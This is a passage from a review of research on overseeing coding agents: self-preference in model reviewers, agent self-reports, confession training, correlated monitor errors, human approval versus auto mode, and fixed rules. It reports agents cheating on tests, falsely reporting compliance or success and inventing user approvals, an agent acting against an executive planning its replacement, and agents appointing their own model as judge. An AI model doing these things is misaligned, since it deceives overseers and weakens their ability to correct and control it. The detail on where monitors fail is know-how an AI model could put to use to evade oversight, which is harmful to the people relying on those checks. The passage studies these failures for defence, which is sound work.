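This supports the view that models prefer a certain style and also happen to write in it. It also shows that the choice of neutral judge matters. Claude Haiku prefers documented code more strongly than Gemini or DeepSeek does, so with Haiku as the neutral judge, DeepSeek, which writes terse code, seemed to favor its own work, and Gemini seemed biased against its own.

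A reviewer with this preference may be too generous to any tidy, well-documented patch, and agents produce many of those. A team could check for this by having the reviewer judge the same patches with and without their docstrings. Removing docstrings doesn't change how the code behaves, so if the verdicts change, the reviewer is responding to presentation. Permanently removing all comments would be a poor solution, since reviewers also use them to understand what the code is supposed to do.

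### Models that prefer other models' work

A model can also favour other models' answers over its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. They scored the answers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and paired answers with nearly equal scores. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

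Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes preferences for length and style, but it does so only if the judge's own answers are typical in length and style. If a judge prefers long answers and writes longer ones than its competitors, that preference will still be counted as self-preference. The pairs are also only roughly equal in quality. Each answer's score was the mean of the two scoring models' ratings, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. But the two models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

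Only three of the 100 requests involved code, so the study provides little evidence about how well any model reviews code. But the results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model. A team can't assume that self-review errs towards approval, because a model that undervalues its own work could reject too many good patches.

For the models with a strong bias, Yang and colleagues replaced overall scores with five separate comparisons, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A code reviewer could similarly give separate verdicts on whether a patch meets the request, handles errors and leaves other behavior unchanged, though nobody has shown that this reduces bias in code review.

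### Coding agents as reviewers and as appointers of reviewers

*The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. In the first, each agent reviewed 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers randomly attributed the code to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author.

Neither agent meaningfully favored code attributed to its own company. Claude rated code labeled as Claude's and as Codex's about equally, while Codex slightly preferred code labeled as its own. Both agents gave somewhat higher ratings to code labeled as a person's. This agrees with Khullar and colleagues' finding that author labels have little effect. Because the labels were random, the experiment doesn't show how the agents judge unlabeled code they wrote themselves.

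The agents showed a different kind of preference when they had to choose a judge. Each received 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or examining a patent, and designed an evaluation system that assigned models to positions of authority. When given no list of candidates, both agents almost always appointed their own model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex generally accepted the suggestion, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time.

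Much of this self-preference seems to come from the surrounding software. When the researchers ran the same Opus 4.6 model directly, without Claude Code, it chose itself as judge only 7% of the time. They found a similar gap when agents chose which company's models a program should call. In that experiment, Claude referred in its recorded reasoning to an instruction file, supplied with Claude Code, about building on Anthropic's models. The researchers found no equally clear explanation in the reasoning about judges, so the cause of that result is a guess.

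For code approval, the appointment result matters more than the ratings. A developer who asks Claude Code to "add an AI reviewer to our merge process" may well get a Claude reviewer without having chosen one. A closely related model would then review the agent's code, even if it showed no self-preference when judging each patch. Teams that want a different reviewer should specify the model and check the resulting configuration.

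### When the better work is human

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they grade the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard.

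Falling short of that standard is not a sign of self-preference. But a model that preferred such work to a person's better version could be favouring itself, favouring model-written work in general, or failing to see what makes the human version better. Roytburg and colleagues' control would help here too, because if the model also preferred another model's inferior work to the human version, its own authorship wouldn't be the reason.

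Two cases from Epoch's October tests suggest that models can overlook serious faults in their own work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. A model that doesn't recognize such faults while working is unlikely to mark them down when it reviews the work.

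A coding agent may have to choose between its own work and an engineer's, either because both have fixed the same bug or because the engineer has edited the agent's patch. Hiding who wrote each version won't help if the agent favours its own for its style or misses the fault in it. Tests that neither of them wrote are a better way to decide, and where there are none, an engineer should choose.

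## What agents report about their own conduct

In self-reporting, an agent states during or after a task what it did and whether it broke a rule. Developers can train agents to do this. The agent still has the whole session in its context, including the tests it skipped and the files it deleted, while a reviewer in a fresh context lacks most of that information. Much of a self-report concerns facts, such as whether the agent ran the tests, which makes it different from rating an action in a follow-up question, where models tend to be lenient.

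### Asking for a report

Asking an agent what it did can reveal cheating it didn't mention while working. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models short programming tasks with visible tests that no correct program could pass, so the models could pass only by cheating. In 55 such cases, the models mentioned the cheat during the task only twice, both times in runs by Haiku, the smallest of the three. Ghosh then asked the same models, in the same conversations, to tell the user what they had changed, why, and anything else worth knowing. All 55 reports disclosed the cheat, although the question didn't mention cheating.

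Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked, so their earlier silence wasn't necessarily concealment. A separate model that read only the final reports identified all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in longer tasks. The researchers tested agents on 4,799 questions about their own sessions, such as what had failed and which risks remained. The agents scored 93.6%, while a model that read only their routine reports scored 52.0%. In one session, the agent had found that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other devices, but it didn't make clear in its progress reports when this would happen. The researchers could ask about such risks because they generated their questions from the full record of each session, but a developer may not know to ask.

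Some models give false reports even when they have the facts. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule in simulated office work. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of its 10. Models that broke more rules also tended to disclose their violations less often, so reports were least informative for the models that most needed monitoring.

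*The Agent Knew* (2026) tested whether agents misreport because they lose track of what happened. In 1,081 violations by open-weight agents that had read the decisive fact beforehand, the agents gave false reports 70% of the time when they asked for permission after acting and 8% of the time otherwise. Giving agents the true activity log before they wrote their reports reduced lies of this kind only from 80% to 71%, so a better memory wouldn't have solved the problem. A late request for permission may be a useful warning sign, though one of the four models lied at about the same rate with or without one.

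### Rewarding the confession separately

If one training score covers both a model's answer and its account of that answer, admitting a violation may lower the score and so give the model an incentive to lie. OpenAI's confessions method, from December 2025, is designed to remove this incentive. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) explain in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* that the method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to confess after the task, and rewards the confession independently of the main answer.

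Suppose an agent skips a required test, and its answer earns one point because the grader doesn't notice. Under a single score, an admission would cost the agent that point. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its point whatever the agent confesses, and an accurate confession earns another. Lying no longer protects anything. If *q* is the chance that the confession's grader rewards a true admission and *d* the chance that it rewards a false denial, then

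advantage of honesty = *q* − *d*

A grader that accepted every confession as true would have *q* = *d* = 1, and the agent would gain nothing by being honest. The method therefore still needs a grader that catches some false denials during training. It also needs developers to keep the two rewards separate, because using confessions to mark down the answers would give the agent a reason to lie again. But this separation means that the confession reward gives the agent no direct reason to stop breaking rules.

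Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler approach that needs no reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model much longer tasks with a second goal that it was told to keep secret.

When asked afterward whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs where it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. Training the model to admit simple factual errors had therefore also led it to admit hidden goals. The training didn't significantly change how often the model achieved the hidden goal.

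### Reporting during the task

A confession after the task may come too late if the agent has already deleted something. In work published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, Lee and colleagues instead trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they misbehave.

Lee and colleagues first generated sessions in 45 synthetic environments, in which an agent pursued a hidden side task while doing the user's work. A labeler that knew the full task marked each tool call that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool next to it. They then fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of contrasting sessions. This trained the models to imitate examples and did not reward honesty in general. They expected teaching one specific habit to be easier than changing the agent's goals.

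They tested the agents in 15 unfamiliar environments from three existing benchmarks, covering code, system administration and simulated office work. The main measure is

undetected misconduct = *P*(misconduct succeeds) × *P*(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

| Model | Undetected, before training | Undetected, after training | Implied share of successful misconduct reported |
|---|---|---|---|
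| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | about 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | about 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | about 78% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that misconduct succeeded as often as before. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did keep carrying out its side tasks. The drop from 56% to 6% therefore mostly reflects harm that became visible. To prevent that harm, the harness would have to act on the report before running the accompanying command.

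The comparison with outside monitors is especially relevant to self-monitoring because GPT-4.1 served as both an agent and an outside monitor. As an outside monitor, with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it missed more misconduct than the trained agents failed to report. It still missed more after being trained on the same sessions. The agents also raised almost no false alarms in harmless sessions.

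However, the reporting agent had an advantage because its instructions stated the side task, while the monitor had to infer a hidden purpose from the agent's actions. This fits the results. Self-reporting did best when each step looked normal on its own, such as choosing an expensive flight, and the monitor did as well or better when a single command revealed the misconduct.

The two methods also caught different cases. The outside monitor missed 38–46% of the misconduct that agents themselves reported. Instructions written to defeat one method tended not to defeat the other, and using both together was the most robust.

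Lee and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to misbehave. An agent managing a company's email learned that an executive wanted to replace it, and had an opportunity to act against him. Agents trained only on assigned side tasks also reported themselves in this test, more reliably when they had more training examples. This is better evidence about spontaneous misconduct, but the situation was staged and the models are old by late 2026.

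### False claims of success in real sessions

In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that claimed more success than the evidence supported, or that weakened a review or test without permission. Some sessions came from the researchers' own agents, and the rest came from a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The dataset covers public GitHub projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, so it overrepresents early adopters. About 69% of it comes from Claude Code.

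Claude Opus 5 labeled the sessions using a written rubric, comparing what the agent had told the user with the tool results and any recorded reasoning. A misleading claim counted even if the agent corrected it later. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code reaching production, or if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe label and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers refined the rubrics by reading flagged sessions and checking the labels against a small set of their own.

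Agents severely misrepresented success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severely weakened oversight in 1.9%. Some claimed that a review had passed before it was finished, or made up a person's approval. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved these choices as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

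At 1.8%, a team that ran 1,000 sessions a week would have about 18 severe cases a week. The true rate could be higher, because doubtful cases were counted as not severe and omissions were hard to spot. The figure for weakened oversight is less representative, since almost half of those cases came from one user whose projects had unusually explicit review rules.

Less serious false claims are far more common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, against the record of the work. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. This figure is higher than the 1.8% mostly because of a lower threshold, since one unsupported detail was enough for a report to count.

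Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The tests didn't check where the code was uploaded, so a reviewer who checked only that they passed would have missed the problem.

Agents seldom correct inaccurate reports about their own conduct unprompted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 16,118 problems that developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. About 23% involved an inaccurate report by the agent, and this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as problems became rarer overall. Of the 1,504 problems of all kinds with a visible resolution, agents fixed 3% on their own and 91% after the developer complained. These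 figures understate self-correction because the data exclude mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected.

### Violations the agent doesn't recognize

The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository may well have believed that it was done. Honesty training can't help in such a case, because an agent can report only what it recognizes as a violation. If *r* is the share of its violations that an agent recognizes and *a* the share of those that it admits, then

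miss rate of self-reporting = 1 − *ra*

Suppose an agent recognizes 60% of its violations. If training raises the share of these that it admits from 50% to 95%, the share of all violations that go unreported falls from 70% to 43%. If the agent admitted every violation it recognized, 40% would still go unreported.

An agent can also know what it did without considering it wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on new data. Most agents that took the shortcut named it or questioned their method. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 78% of its cheating runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1%, compared with 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that considers the shortcut good work could describe its method truthfully and still answer "no" when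 asked whether it had cheated.

Prasad and colleagues told agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but this didn't reduce cheating, which occurred in 56.3% of runs with the instruction and 55.6% without it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that agents called their own approach a hack or cheating in 34% of the episodes in which they cheated. This is a lower bound on how often they recognized the cheating, because some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning.

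The wording of the question affects how much a model admits. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model admitted most when asked directly about a hidden goal and least when asked whether it had done harm. Some of its hidden goals, such as booking unnecessarily expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. The model also admitted to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, so its admissions weren't a reliable record of its actions.

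Overeager actions are probably the hardest to catch this way. An agent that took "clean up old branches" to include remote ones would honestly report that it had deleted the old branches as requested, because it had no hidden goal and wouldn't consider the deletion a violation. Lee and colleagues' tests involved hidden tasks or a conflict with the agent's own goals, so they don't show whether an agent trained this way would report a well-meant mistake.

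It therefore makes sense to ask agents what they did, as well as whether they did anything wrong. An agent can answer "Which branches did you delete, and where did the user ask for that?" without recognizing a violation, and a person or another model can check the answer against the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this kind of checking. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and looks for typical kinds of false claims. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in real reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report, so it could miss a deletion that the agent left out.

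## What second reviewers, human approval and fixed rules add

Every check described so far misses some bad actions, so teams often add a second model, a person who approves each step, or a fixed rule that software applies without judgment. How much this helps depends on how often the new check catches what the existing one misses.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *p* of bad actions, and an action runs only if both approve it. With *r* for the correlation between their misses,

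both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, both monitors miss 1% of bad actions when their misses are independent (*r* = 0) and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. If they miss exactly the same actions (*r* = 1), both miss 10%, so the second monitor adds nothing. In general, the second monitor lowers the miss rate by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so *r* is the share of the possible benefit lost to overlap.

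A second monitor with a veto also adds false alarms. The more its rejections overlap with the first monitor's, the fewer false alarms it adds and the fewer additional bad actions it catches. If each monitor rejects a share *f* of good actions, and *s* is the correlation between those rejections, the pair rejects a share *f* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). With *f* at 5%, that is 9.75% if the false alarms are independent and about 7.4% if *s* is 0.5.

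### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

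These percentages can't be used as *r*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They matter for review because a model that would have made the author's mistake tends to mark it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. The researchers also grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with similarly able models from other developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

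Those models are old by now. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a more recent estimate of *r* itself. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 pairs, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges, a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

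effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people happened to reject, in which case the models' mistakes are less alike than they appear.

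*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table applies these values to two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions.

| Pair of monitors | *r* | Bad actions both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families (SynthAVE) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 4.5% |
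| Same family (SynthAVE) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 10.0% |

A reviewer from a different model family is therefore the better choice, but most of the gain comes from having a second reviewer at all. The table is only a rough guide, because the correlations come from labeling tasks and cover all errors, not just misses.

Other evidence on model families is mixed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and neither a change of family nor a change of prompt removed the shared errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing who had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjustments for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each author's errors. (Jing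 and colleagues found a similar overlap between models from two developers.)

### Second reviewers for code

Song also tested pairs of reviewers on the errors planted in Claude's work. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, another developer's model, found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was a different model from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from a third developer, scored no higher than Claude did alone. Song couldn't verify the remaining records of Claude's reviews either.

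In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer read a draft program and wrote the final version without running any code. The table shows how many of 116 recent programming problems each arrangement solved.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

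When GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote Claude's programs, it repaired three that failed and broke 13 that worked. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but Claude alone did at least as well as the pair for about half the money. A reviewer from another company can make the result worse if it is weaker at programming and can overwrite the code. A reviewer that could only comment or block would have raised false alarms instead.

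Some mistakes that models share come from the request itself. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program. It tested 48 programs, written by various agents and models, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance, and many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have helped more if the programs' errors had been independent.

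In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a GPT model reviewed 110 faulty programs that a Claude model had written and that had passed their visible tests. A single reading caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Adding readings by two other groups of models raised the share of faulty programs caught to 48.2% and the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0%. For 44 of the 57 faulty programs that no reviewer flagged, two models later judged that the specification didn't settle what the program should do. Another reviewer is unlikely to help in those cases, because only the user knows what was intended.

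### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval with auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

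The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers did not, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode did not. The rest of this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
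| Person approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If human approval and auto mode could each veto a command, together they would block 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone and 76 points more than human approval alone.

Human testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of these too, or about 16 commands. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people as well. But the gain is small mainly because the testers caught few commands of any kind. Even without this overlap, their 16 catches would have added only 1.5 points.

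Testers also became less vigilant as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer with a real database at stake might check more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode misses far more when requests are deliberately vague.

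The study also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, so it doesn't show how many needless interruptions came with each catch. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Adding a tester's veto would have lowered that to 10.4%.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions in the invented example with 20 harmful actions in 10,000, and OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, although judging a plan is different from judging a command.

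Several studies describe approval turning into a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, which makes it harder for them to intervene when it matters.

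The prompts may also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (some reports had both problems). A person who approves `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the prompt what the script contains. Auto mode failed for the same reason in Wu and colleagues' tests with destructive tools.

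In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes faulty in a way that made the checks fail, and sometimes faulty but able to pass them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose them or misread the evidence they had, and they remained highly confident. So human review adds least on plausible but wrong patches, where model reviewers also have the most trouble.

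*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much better result for human approval. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote standing rules such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". People who wrote rules stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model review did, so approving each action worked at least as well as using the model.

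Yan's results may differ from Anthropic's because Yan's participants encountered problems more often. They had practiced on examples and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an overreaching action. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, which is closer to daily work with a coding agent.

Yan's result also complicates the idea that people would decide better in advance. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically.

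Human supervision can also help with agents that operate a screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised such an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, though their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but may lead to worse decisions. This favors designs like Auto-review, which refer very few actions to the user, provided that the model refers the right ones.

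### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from actual use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as rows deleted from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

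This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 20 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 317 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 833 in auto mode, including those 20, the seriously harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm.

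Users also chose between auto mode and manual approval, so those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the measure of unrequested harm relied on a model's grades. A causal comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

### What a fixed rule can guarantee

A sandbox that cuts off the network stops an upload whether or not any model rates it safe. A rule on the Git server against deleting branches would have stopped the agent that took "clean up old branches" to include remote ones. Such a rule applies the same way however many commands the agent has run, and no justification in the transcript can change the result. It protects only against the actions it covers, and only if the software that enforces it works.

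Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect systems like it "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". They say the design trades determinism for expressivity. They add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look benign or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

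Even an absolute prohibition may fail if a model has to apply it. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, whatever the user says, but the classifier can block only the uploads it recognizes as leaks. A deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings doesn't depend on that recognition, because it takes effect before the classifier runs.

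Fixed rules provide this certainty but can't take meaning into account. The server rule would also block branch deletions that the user did want, because software can compare names and dates but can't determine what the user intended. A rule that matches one command also doesn't cover other ways to get the same result.

Built-in controls can enforce few of the security rules that developers write down. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined security rules from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and found that Claude Code's built-in controls could apply only about 4% to 16% of them without extra code, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Never run `npm publish`", which forbids releasing a software package, but not "Never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to decide what counts as a secret.

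The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found. A team could enforce some of the others with its own code, such as a program that scans for passwords before each upload. Still, both kinds of rule look alike in the file, and nothing indicates which ones the software will enforce.

An agent can also combine permitted actions into something that nobody permitted. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can mail the records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A rule or a person that considers one step at a time will miss such a combination, while a model with the earlier steps in its transcript might notice it.

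### Written instructions and enforced gates

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of written rules with a gate, a model-free filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts switched off, and three of the four also faced situations that encouraged breaking a rule.

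With the gate in place, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests. In sessions with no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

These numbers confirm that the gate worked, but they are little help in judging the rules file. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the file were never tested on the mock service without the gate, so it is unknown how often they would have crossed. Five attempts are also too few for a comparison.

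Codex unexpectedly did worse with the file, which had one rule to add a safeguard against duplicate requests and another to do exactly what the task said. Codex added the safeguard where the task didn't call for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task and scored about the same as before. When written rules conflict like this, each agent has to decide which one to follow.

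### Fixed checks alongside a model

A fixed check and a model work differently, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two models. Dong's study offers some direct evidence from an experiment in which a program checked whether every number in a scientific report matched its source files. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

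Dong also planted faults in 140 sets of data. A program that tested the data against its documentation flagged 92, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Both missed 28, close to the 26 or so expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (*r*) was about 0.07. Two monitors with that correlation that each missed 10% of bad actions would together miss about 1.6%, compared with 4.5% for an average pair in Kohli's panel. The program also raised no false alarms on the clean data, so using it alongside the model added none.

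Low overlap is useful only if both checks detect real faults. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a rule checker and a trained monitor flagged 131 of the same agent runs, close to the 136 expected by chance. But the rule checker also flagged only 178 failed runs, compared with 171 expected by chance. Its rules may have caught violations that matter for other reasons, but they were almost no help in finding failed runs.
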